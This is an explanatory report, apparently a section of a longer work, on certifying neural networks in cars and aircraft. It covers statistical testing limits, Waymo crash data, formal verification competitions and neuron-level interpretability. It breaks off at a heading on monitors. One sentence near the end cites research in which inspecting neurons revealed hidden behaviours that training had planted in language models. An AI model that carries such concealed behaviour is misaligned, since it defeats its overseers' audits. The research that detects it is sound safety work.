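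EASA issued the first formal proposal for rules, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It responds to the requirements for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act, and covers AI that assists people or works alongside them. Comments closed in March 2026, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that EASA had yet to publish its responses. The proposal sets out a general framework, and Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported plans for a second proposal in 2026 to apply it to particular areas of aviation.

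The industry committee behind the 2021 statement of concerns is writing the more detailed process in a draft standard, ED-324/ARP6983. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, gave a publication target of June 2026. At the time, the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from its first ballot. It missed the June target, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the document as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026.

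The first edition will apply only to networks that developers train on labelled examples and freeze before use. It will go no higher than DAL C, a limit that SAE International and EUROCAE present as protection against the uncertainties of a new technology. Their draft treats safety in machine learning as meeting set performance thresholds while accepting some error, whereas the strict reading of ISO 26262 requires developers to take every failed test seriously.

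The FAA is moving in the same direction, but in less detail. In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, it distinguished learned AI, which stays fixed in service, from learning AI, which keeps changing, and called for an incremental approach. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a 2021–2024 US research project, recommends new standards and certification processes specifically for AI.

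Werner and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that aviation still had no certification process for AI-based systems. There was no general process, but regulators can deal with individual products, as the FAA did with Collins Aerospace's low-risk altitude recommender. A neural network that uses camera images to help land an aircraft has no known precedent for approval.

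## How much testing and operation would show that failures are rare enough?

Testers can measure how often a network fails without understanding its weights. They give it inputs with known answers, or observe it in service, and count the failures. This is the most direct substitute for reading the code, and it works the same way for conventional programs. However, safety targets for cars and aircraft allow so few failures that showing a system meets them takes a very large number of trials.

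### The rule of three

Suppose a component fails on each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. The probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Testers who have seen no failures can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p for which such a run would have had less than a 5% chance. The largest value they can't rule out satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so

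p ≈ 3/n

If a component has no failures in n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For a runway detector that finds the runway in all of 300 independent images, the upper limit on the miss rate is 1%. To meet a SOTIF validation target of one unwanted braking event in 100,000 hours, testers need 300,000 hours without one. Failures raise the limit to about 4.7/n after one and 6.3/n after two.

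*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the US research organisation RAND, applied this calculation to driverless cars. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. One death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

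Showing that the cars are better than human drivers takes much longer:

| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, if none occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| Rate to within 20% of its true value | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
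| Rate 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

The mileage in the last row gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it exists. At the same speed, the 100 cars would need about 500 years to drive 11 billion miles.

Aviation usually sets a stricter limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which would take three billion failure-free hours to demonstrate. A thousand aircraft flying continuously would need about 340 years to accumulate those hours. The target is reasonable because a system that just meets it would still have about a 10% chance of causing at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

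### Why aviation relies on process evidence

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) examines ways to shorten such tests, including running many copies at once. If the allowed chance of failure during a ten-hour flight is one in a billion, a system that just meets that limit will run for ten billion hours on average before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, it would take 114 years on average to see one failure.

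Another method is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one program, the probability of failure per input was 0.98 after the programmers removed one bug and 0.0008 after they removed six. Butler and Finelli extended the trend and estimated that the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

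Littlewood and Strigini explain why progress slows down. Bugs that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so those that remain are increasingly rare. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. They also calculated what an observer with no other information should expect after t₀ hours without a failure:

probability of surviving another t hours = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

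After 1,000 failure-free hours, there is an even chance of a failure within the next 1,000. A good record for the development method adds little assurance. If the method has succeeded on all ten previous products and the observer knows nothing else, it has an 11/12 chance, or about 92%, of succeeding on the next.

The aviation standards bodies had already given up on numerical targets for software. According to their guidance from the time, quoted by Littlewood and Strigini, no existing method of estimating the probability of software errors was trustworthy enough for certification. Similarly, DO-178C explicitly offers no guidance on predictions from development metrics, such as software structure, in a passage quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. The standard therefore does not treat measures of structure as a way to calculate a failure rate.

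Code-level evidence was a fallback for ordinary software too. Nobody demonstrated three billion failure-free hours for flight-control programs before they entered service, so it would be inconsistent to reject a neural network only because its developers can't demonstrate that either.

Looking back at the debate, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, point out that good development practice is mainly evidence that a program may contain no faults at all. That is plausible for a few lines of code that warn about the landing gear, but the developers of a camera network that misses 0.5% of its test images already know that it fails and need to know how often.

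Faster computers let testers run far more tests than they could in 1993. Butler and Finelli had calculated that a system receiving only one input a day could be shown to meet the aviation target in 1.3 years of testing, if each test took a tenth of a second. But simulated tests raise other doubts, such as whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that checks the results is correct. The lowest failure probability that testers can demonstrate depends on the system and on the evidence they can collect about it. Littlewood and Strigini reject the claim, often attributed to them, that one fixed limit applies to all software.

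### Combining tests with earlier evidence

Assessors usually know something about a component before its final tests. Conservative Bayesian inference lets them use this knowledge without assigning a probability to every possible failure rate. An assessor might state only a 90% chance that the component meets its design target. Many probability distributions fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence after accounting for the test results.

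Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, apply the method to classifiers in automated cars. Let a be the assessor's prior confidence that the failure probability is at most a target t, and let b be the higher limit that the tests should support. After n trials without failure,

confidence in b = a(1 − t)^n / [a(1 − t)^n + (1 − a)(1 − b)^n]

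The formula assumes that a component meeting the target only just meets it, which makes a clean record less likely. It also assumes that a component exceeding the limit only just exceeds it, which makes a clean record more likely. Both assumptions make a clean record weaker evidence that the component meets the target.

Suppose the developers of a sign detector aimed for at most one failure in 100,000 trials, and the assessor needs 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most one in 10,000. With 90% prior confidence that the detector meets its target, about 8,300 failure-free trials are enough, compared with 30,000 under the rule of three. With 50% prior confidence, the assessor needs about 32,700, so weak prior evidence does not reduce the testing required. If the assessor wants to claim the design target itself (b = t), confidence stays at its prior value however many trials the detector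 passes.

The saving therefore depends on where the 90% came from. Salako and Muhammad suggest sources such as independent test results, robustness analyses and experience with comparable systems. For a network, full MC/DC coverage of the inference code would be poor support for the 90%, because tests can achieve it with almost any set of weights.

One failure can undo most of the progress. Suppose the assessor believes that no detector of this kind can have a failure probability below one in a million, and the detector fails on the next trial after the assessor's confidence reaches 95%. The confidence falls to about 17%, and restoring it to 95% takes about 54,000 trials in total, with no further failures.

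### Records that do not say what went wrong

In August 2026, Salako and Muhammad focused mainly on incomplete failure records. They considered a monitor that either allows a car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger, but a log might record only that it failed.

If there are no failures, ignoring the type of failure makes no difference. In one scenario, the monitor fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions. An assessor who uses only the total number of failures then needs roughly ten billion more correct decisions to regain 95% confidence, while an assessor who takes the type of failure into account needs about ten trillion. If the assessor thinks a good monitor might never make this type of mistake, no number of correct decisions is enough, because seeing the mistake once is strong evidence that the monitor is not a good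 one.

These figures are illustrative, and the researchers did not derive them from the risk of actual crashes. But they show that leaving out detail is not cautious, even when the assessor makes pessimistic assumptions about everything else. Missed dangers and false alarms also have different consequences, which is another reason to record them separately.

The type of failure is not always easy to establish. If the monitor brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary. Someone has to reconstruct what the car and the other road users would have done without the braking, and the answer depends on a model of their behaviour.

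### From an aircraft target to a single image

Safety engineers set targets for aircraft and cars, whereas machine-learning developers measure errors on images. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025), a paper from NASA's Ames Research Center, connects these targets to these errors for a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a "No Entry" sign. Pai expects regulators to require failure probabilities for learned components, as they already do for hardware.

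The pilots should see the sign themselves, so a malfunction of this warning would have only minor effects. The target is therefore one malfunction in 1,000 flight hours. The engineers divide this target among the parts of the system and limit the learned component to two missed signs in 10,000 taxi operations.

The component processes 12 images as the aircraft approaches a sign, and confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least six. It therefore fails only if the network misses the sign in seven or more. If m is the probability of a miss in one image and the images are independent,

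probability of missing the sign = Σ C(12, i) × mⁱ × (1 − m)^(12−i), for i from 7 to 12

Here C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images from 12. With m = 0.124, the result is almost exactly two in 10,000. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin, which lowers the result to about five in 100,000. A network that misses one image in ten could therefore meet a target of two failures in 10,000.

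This works only if the misses are spread across the signs, as with the stop-sign detector in BSI's example for ISO/PAS 8800. If the network always missed one sign in ten and always detected the rest, it would still meet the 10% requirement, but the component would fail in 10% of approaches, 500 times the limit.

Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent. The calculation is for setting requirements, and testers still have to verify the component with realistic image sequences. By the rule of three, they would need 15,000 independent approaches without a missed sign to support the limit of two in 10,000. Pai also calculates that measuring the miss rate for single images to within 1.2 percentage points takes 26,393 independent images. Testing on single images is a useful check on the network, but it can't replace testing on whole approaches.

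Average accuracy would be an even worse measure. If only 1% of the test images contain a sign, a network that never reports one is 99% accurate but misses every sign. Pai avoids this problem by measuring the miss rate only on images that contain a sign. The analysis leaves out false alarms, so Pai calls the current requirements too optimistic.

### Independence, conditions and retraining

The rule of three assumes independent trials, and counting images or miles can greatly overstate how many there are. Ten thousand frames from one drive on a clear motorway are closer to a single trial than to 10,000. Salako and Muhammad found that if the assessor has some doubt about independence, confidence first rises as failure-free trials accumulate but eventually falls towards zero. A very long run without failure may only mean that conditions have stayed easy, and that explanation becomes more plausible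 as the run gets longer.

The trials also have to resemble the conditions of use. Littlewood and Strigini note that a program's reliability always refers to a particular environment, and that nobody could convert a result from one environment into a prediction for another. If developers have labelled data for each condition, they can reweight a network's error rates to suit a new environment, such as an airline's snowier airports, but they can't do this for a condition that never occurred in the test.

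Finally, the component must not change. Even for conventional software, Littlewood and Strigini see no limit to how much a bad fix could increase the failure rate. A programmer can at least examine which functions an edited line affects. But retraining can shift every weight in a network at once, so developers can't confine the change to the case they wanted to correct. Salako and Muhammad apply their results only between significant software updates, and they count further training and a changed decision threshold as such updates.

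Retraining makes the mileage requirements much harder to meet. At the speed Kalra and Paddock assumed, 1,000 cars drive about 219 million miles a year. If their developer retrains the network every three months, each version drives only about 55 million miles. That is a fifth of what it would need to show that its death rate is no higher than the US rate, even if it had no fatal crashes.

Developers can run recorded journeys through the new network to check whether it still handles them correctly. But if they trained it on the old network's failures, its success on them is weak evidence that it will handle new situations. Statisticians have developed ways to carry over part of the earlier evidence, but these assume that the new version is probably no worse, and that assumption needs its own support. A cautious developer would release the new version to a few vehicles first and add more as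 evidence accumulates, so that fewer people are exposed if it is worse.

### What driverless cars have shown so far

RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warned that it might be impossible to measure safety accurately until many automated vehicles were on the road. That has largely proved correct. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It collected this evidence by running a public service, so none of it was available when the service began.

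Waymo takes its crash data from the reports that US companies must file with the road safety agency NHTSA. It compares these crashes with police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaves out motorways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It counts crashes regardless of fault. The table shows the numbers behind its published rates. The 95% intervals are calculated from these numbers using Waymo's Poisson method for crash rates, with the human rate taken as exact.

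| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

These differences are too large to be due to chance, but they could be partly due to the comparison method. Waymo designed the method but published it in peer-reviewed journals, and the data are public. The method adjusts the human injury-crash rate upward because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%, so the conclusion does not depend on it.

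The human benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers and older cars. Waymo chose this benchmark to measure its cars' effect on current road safety, and says it lacks the mileage data to calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers. The comparison does not adjust for the time of day either, although human crash rates are higher late at night.

According to thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries*, the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety objects that Waymo's total mileage was only about 0.004% of what Americans drive in a year. This objection is statistically weak, because the precision of the comparison with human drivers depends on how many crashes Waymo's cars would have had at the human rate, not on their share of national mileage. It is a better objection to generalising from Waymo's record to other conditions. For instance,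 Waymo's cities have no appreciable snow, so the record can't show how the cars would cope with it.

Another criticism is that robotaxis sometimes drive empty, so there are fewer people in them who could be injured. Waymo replies that this is unlikely to explain the whole reduction, since an empty car can still hurt people outside it. The 93% reduction in crashes that injured pedestrians supports this.

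Deaths alone do not provide enough data. At the 2013 US average rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over this distance. Waymo's mileage is still just short of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed with no deaths, and there has been a death. In January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another vehicle died. This death counts regardless of blame, because the human death rate also includes people killed by other drivers. The national average is also a poor benchmark because it covers motorways and rural roads.

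The comparison is also uncertain for some less common types of crash. Human drivers would have had 13 head-on collisions with an airbag deployment, and Waymo's cars had nine, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The improvement varies by crash type. Among crashes with an airbag deployment, Waymo's cars had 95% fewer with other vehicles at intersections, but only 41% fewer rear-end collisions.

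All these figures describe the complete vehicle, with its cameras, lidar, radar, maps and conventional software, across many software versions. They can't show how often any one network fails, because other parts of the car may have compensated for its errors. The figures are strong evidence about the service as a whole, in the places where it has operated.

### What recalls added

Software with a low crash rate can still have a specific dangerous behaviour. In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, and the software predicted the pickup's movement incorrectly. Waymo recalled the software in 444 vehicles two months later. Both cars ran the same software and met the same unusual scene, so a safety calculation that treated the collisions as independent would have underestimated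 the chance of two such crashes on the same day.

In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 vehicles because the vehicles could drive past stopped school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, had recorded at least 19 cases since the start of the school year. None had injured a child, so the injury statistics did not include them.

A safety performance indicator for stopped school buses could have revealed the problem earlier if someone had thought to include one. It would count encounters with stopped buses instead of miles. To show that the cars illegally pass fewer than one stopped bus in 10,000, Waymo would need 30,000 independent encounters without a violation, and would have to restart the count after any update that could change how the cars respond.

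## What can formal proof and inspection of a network's internals show?

Counting failures takes many trials because each trial covers only one situation. A single mathematical proof can cover infinitely many inputs, and developers can rerun it after every update. For a network, the nearest equivalents to static analysis and code review are such proofs and the study of individual neurons, respectively.

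### Proving a property of a small network

A network verifier is a program that checks whether a trained network has a given property. The property consists of a region of inputs and a condition that the output must meet everywhere in that region. The verifier searches the region for an input whose output breaks the condition. If it finds a counterexample, anyone can check it by running the network on that input. If it rules out every such input, it has proved the property. It can also run out of time before doing either.

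Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, use an example with one input x, two hidden ReLU units and one output:

hidden 1 = ReLU(x)

hidden 2 = ReLU(−x)

output = hidden 1 + hidden 2

They write that the output always equals the input, but with these weights it is the absolute value of the input, so −1 becomes 1. Suppose x is a car's distance in metres from the lane centre, negative to the left, and the output is the size of the steering correction in degrees. Engineers want to prove that the correction never exceeds 1.5 degrees when the car is within a metre of the centre.

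The simplest method, interval bounds, replaces each number with a range and carries the ranges through the network:

| | x from −1 to 1 | x from −1 to 0 | x from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| Hidden 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 |
| Output | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

The upper bound for the whole region is 2, so the verifier can't prove the property. No input produces 2. The bound is too loose because the method treats the hidden units as independent, although they are never both on. If the verifier splits the region at zero, the upper bound is 1 in each half, which proves the property for every x between −1 and 1.

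A better method keeps track of how each unit depends on x. When a unit's sum s is between −1 and 1, ReLU(s) is at most (s + 1)/2. Hidden 1 is therefore at most (x + 1)/2, and hidden 2 is at most (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds these bounds, x cancels and leaves an upper bound of 1, so it doesn't need to split the region.

Larger networks usually need both linear bounds and splitting. A verifier that splits on every unit may have to check up to 2ⁿ cases for n units. Katz and colleagues proved that the verification problem is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast in the worst case as networks grow.

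### Collision avoidance

Katz and colleagues tested their verifier, Reluplex, on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for drones. The 45 networks together take up less than three megabytes and replaced a lookup table of more than two gigabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU units in six layers. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the two aircraft's speeds. It scores five advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong left or right turn, and the system selects the one with the lowest score.

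The team checked ten properties, including these:

| Property | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | Proved for 41 networks, unresolved for 4 | 110 hours |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| With the intruder directly ahead, the network never advises "clear of conflict" (two properties) | Both proved for 42 networks | 11 hours |
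| When another aircraft is close by and coming from the left, the advice is always "strong right" | Proved for the 1 network tested | 5 hours |
| With a large vertical separation after a "weak left", the network advises "weak left" again or "clear of conflict" | False for the 1 network tested | 11 hours |

Reluplex kept these times manageable by splitting only on units that repeatedly caused trouble. After it had split on about a tenth of the units, the bounds often settled the rest.

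A counterexample shows that the network violates the property, but people still have to decide whether the network or the property is wrong. The researchers concluded that the behaviour of the 35 networks that failed the second property was acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat the previous advisory. The failure in the last row was a real discrepancy with the lookup table. Simulations had also revealed it, and the developers planned to correct it by retraining.

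Earlier certification work on the system used 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even that many tests leave some situations unchecked, whereas a proof covers every situation within its region. But these proofs concern only the advisories. They don't show that the aircraft will avoid a collision, which also depends on how the aircraft move and whether they follow the advice.

### The 2026 competition

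Researchers compare verifiers in a yearly competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest one, whose main track tested 13 tools on 3,373 questions about 467 networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with splitting, answered 94% of the questions, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The competition still includes 186 questions about ACAS Xu, now with a limit of 116 seconds each.

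| Network | Weights | Inputs | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Suitable advisories |
| Estimators of an aircraft part's remaining life | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | Estimate stays in an expected range or moves in the right direction |
| Traffic-sign readers | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | Same answer after small changes to the pixels |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | Same answer after changes to anything from one pixel to all of them |

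Only 18 of the competition's questions concerned VGG-16, its largest network, while nearly a third concerned sentence classifiers with about 4,000 weights. The 94% success rate is therefore weak evidence about networks the size of VGG-16.

Developers can make proofs easier by training a network for that purpose, but it becomes less accurate. One set of questions used networks trained in this way on CIFAR-10 photographs. When α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds per photograph, it produced these results for the two standard-width networks:

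| Largest change to each pixel | Correct answers | Correct answers also proved robust |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 of its range | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| 8/255 of its range | 57.2% | 35.5% |

The conventionally trained network that Bazinet and colleagues used on the same collection classified about 94% of images correctly. A developer of a sign reader would have to decide whether guarantees against small pixel changes justify that many more errors on ordinary images.

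### What a robustness proof leaves out

Most of the image properties in the competition are forms of local robustness. A network is locally robust at an input, within a distance δ, if its answer stays the same when each number in the input changes by at most δ. Katz and colleagues tested this at five points for one ACAS Xu network. At one of those points, Reluplex found a counterexample for δ = 0.05 but proved robustness for δ = 0.025.

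Such a proof covers a small box around one input. If five inputs each run from 0 to 1 and δ is 0.1, each box is 0.2 wide in every direction, so 5⁵ = 3,125 boxes fill the space. A verifier could check them all. For the digit reader's 784 pixels, filling the space takes 5⁷⁸⁴ boxes, or about 10⁵⁴⁸. Most contain only noise, but nobody can list the ones that contain digits.

Developers prove robustness around a sample of test images. The next image from the camera will usually fall outside the regions these proofs cover, even if it shows the same road a second later. The share of test images with a proof is a statistic like any other test result, and applies to new images only if the sample represents them.

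Robustness is also different from correctness. A network that labels every image "empty road" is perfectly robust, and a verifier can quickly prove it.

To prove that a network detects pedestrians, engineers would have to define the set of all images that contain one. They can define "intruder directly ahead" for ACAS Xu because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds, but they can't write "contains a pedestrian" as a formula over pixels, so they have no specification to prove.

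Some competition networks work around this by using another network to generate the images. This generator takes a distance and four numbers that vary the scene, and produces a camera image of a vehicle at that distance. A second network estimates the distance from the image, and the verifier checks that the estimate is close to the requested distance. The joined network has up to 68 million weights but only five inputs, so engineers can state the property easily. However, the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so it does not apply to a lorry lying on its side if the generator never produces one.

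### Rounding and faulty verifiers

Many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but the computer running the network rounds its results, and the order of its additions can change them. Suppose a verifier proves that "strong right" always has the lowest score by at least 0.00001. If rounding can shift a score by 0.0001, the aircraft's computer might still choose a different advisory. Developers can prevent this by proving a margin larger than the worst possible rounding error, or by using a verifier that accounts for rounding on the aircraft's hardware.

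Verifiers also make rounding errors. Reluplex checked its accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and corrected it when necessary, but Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this did not guarantee a correct result. The competition's organisers changed their rules in 2026 because the earlier tolerances could in principle have let them accept both a proof and a counterexample for the same question.

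Verifiers can also have ordinary bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner had one such error, another tool had 94, and the last-placed tool had 955, partly because of a late bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no recorded errors, although its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

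Ladner and colleagues' long-term goal is to require verifiers to output proofs that another program can check. The assessor would then have to trust the checker but not the verifier. A checker could be a fairly short conventional program, so code review and structural coverage would be useful evidence that it is correct.

### Credit for partial proofs

Proof can still be useful for certification despite these limits. DO-178C has a supplement on formal methods, DO-333, which lets developers replace some reviews and tests with formal analysis. They have to justify that the method never reports a false property as true, so rounding errors and bugs in verifiers matter. Agogino and colleagues include formal methods in their evidence for learned components in aircraft.

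A partial specification can still exclude a specific dangerous behaviour. DO-178C uses structural coverage to look for functions that nobody requested, but this check fails for networks. A proof that ACAS Xu never advises "clear of conflict" with an intruder directly ahead rules out one such behaviour throughout a stated region, without requiring anyone to interpret the individual weights. Collins Aerospace gave the same reason for contributing its remaining-life estimators to the competition. One of its properties requires the estimate to move in the expected direction when the sensor readings change.

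The case for formal proof is strongest for small networks in control tasks. Their few inputs are measured quantities with known ranges, and they often replace an older algorithm that can serve as a specification. Developers can sometimes prove a property of the whole control loop. In one set of competition questions, the verifier had to show that a network controlling a simulated drone would bring it back to a steady state. Another small network represented the drone's motion, so a proof applies to a real drone only if that second network imitates the real motion well enough.

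The competition's new property language can also describe relations between two networks. Developers could use this to prove that, within a chosen region of inputs, a quantized or retrained network's outputs never differ from the approved network's by more than a stated amount. This would help because any update can change a network's behaviour everywhere, but comparing two large networks is harder than proving a property of one.

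### Explaining one answer at a time

In a rule such as "brake if A and (B or C)", A has the same meaning wherever it appears, and the rules of the programming language determine exactly how the parts produce the result. To read a network the same way, a reviewer would need parts with stable meanings and a complete account of how they combine.

Feature attribution, a more modest method, explains a single answer by scoring each input's contribution to it. For images, the result is usually a heat map. If the map for a detected pedestrian highlights the pavement instead of the person, the network may be relying on the wrong part of the image.

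The shares can be misleading even in a tiny network. Suppose a network decides whether to brake from two signals, each 0 or 1:

output = 1 − ReLU(1 − camera − radar)

The output is 1 if either signal is 1. When both are 1, slightly changing or completely removing just one of them leaves the output the same. A method based on either test gives both signals zero credit, although removing both would change the output to 0.

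Shapley values avoid this by averaging each input's contribution over every order in which the inputs could be added. Here they give each signal half the credit. They would do the same for a network that averages the two signals, which would also output 1. If the radar then failed, the first network would still output 1, but the second would output only 0.5. Two networks with the same explanation for one case can therefore behave differently in another.

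Experiments have revealed further failures of heat maps. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, starting from the output end. Two popular methods still produced similar heat maps even when many layers were random. A line count also stays the same when the weights change. In 2019 Amirata Ghorbani and colleagues showed that a tiny change to an image can greatly alter the heat map without altering the network's answer.

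### Does each neuron have one job?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find parts with stable meanings inside a network. Neurons are the obvious candidates, but many seemed to respond to several unrelated things. A famous one in the image classifier InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same ones to represent unrelated concepts.

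In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers had misread this evidence. He works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped find the original examples. According to the news article *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), he now thinks the famous neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share.

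The essay's main figures come from preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B. Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately and estimated that about 90% of these halves had one main job. Another 7% had two related jobs, and he did not yet understand 2–4%. He presents this as a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on what counts as one job. He also retrained versions of InceptionV1 with an improved design and found 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. InceptionV1 is closer than Qwen3-32B to the networks in cars because it also processes images.

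In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a November study also from Goodfire, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in another language model. A second model used these descriptions to distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When the researchers switched neurons off, replacing their strong outputs with values predicted from the descriptions repaired 73% of the repairable damage. They acknowledge that some neurons are "genuinely polysemantic", meaning they have several unrelated functions.

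*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from the AI company Anthropic, examines what neurons add to a model's output. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. A neuron can still have different roles in different texts. For example, one adds the name "John" both when the text is about who wrote the fourth Gospel and when it is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. Shone and Dunlap also found that a model usually spreads a single fact over many neurons, although most of those neurons have a recognisable connection to the fact.

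Critics doubt that the field is close to understanding whole models. The news article on Cammarata's essay quotes Chris Potts of Stanford University, who considers the essay little more than a hunch, and reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% measure different things, and understanding a model's individual parts does not guarantee understanding what the whole model will do.

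### What an assessor still lacks

The new results make it more plausible that neurons have stable meanings, but they don't fully explain how neurons combine. Suppose an assessor knows that one neuron in a pedestrian detector responds to dark clothing and another to legs. Whether the network detects a pedestrian still depends on how strongly these and many other neurons respond, and on the weights that connect them. A short description that recovers 73% of a neuron's effect leaves out details that could change the result in a close case.

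The unexplained remainder is also large in absolute terms. A network with a million neurons has two million positive and negative halves, and 3% of those is 60,000. A rare dangerous behaviour could depend on some of them, and the percentage of neurons understood does not limit how much harm the others can do.

Tigges and colleagues' results offer some hope of a shorter review. When they kept only the strongest 7.8% of the neuron outputs they studied for each piece of text, the prediction error of the one model they tested rose by just 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the measurement on 23 models, allowing the same increase in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold, so a reviewer would have more to read in a larger model. Average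 error is also a poor guide to which neurons a safety review can ignore, because a neuron that matters only for wheelchair users would hardly affect the average.

Two leading research teams have moved away from seeking the complete account of how a network works that an assessor would need. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports a similar change at Anthropic, where the team used to focus on fully understanding networks and now prioritizes safety uses within about 18 months.

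Inspection is currently more useful for finding problems than for showing that there are none. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that inspecting neurons helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours that further training had added to language models. The developers of an aircraft detector could look for neurons that raise its score for the wrong reason. If one responds to a particular kind of cloud, they can collect pictures of such clouds and test whether the network reports aircraft in them. In SOTIF terms, they would have found a possible triggering condition without waiting for it to occur in flight.

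Existing standards leave some room for evidence from inspecting a network. ISO 26262 recommends walk-throughs and inspections, which Salay and Czarnecki considered usable only if people can interpret the model. UL 4600 lets developers offer an explanation as evidence if they can show that it supports a particular claim. In aviation, EASA's first AI roadmap treats explainability and learning assurance as separate parts of trustworthy AI. Cima and colleagues set out to identify which gaps in learning assurance, "if any", explanation methods could fill. Agogino and colleagues' summary of the evidence for verification names coverage, traceability and formal methods but not explanations. A developer who wants to rely on an explanation therefore has to show that it describes the network correctly, for example by using it to predict the network's answers on new images and running the network to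 check.

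## Can monitors and redundancy reduce what the network itself must show?

Developers who cannot fully test or inspect a network, or prove it correct, can still limit the harm it does by surrounding it with conventional parts that check or overrule it. Safety then depends less on the network and more on software that people can read.

### A monitor, a switch and a fallback

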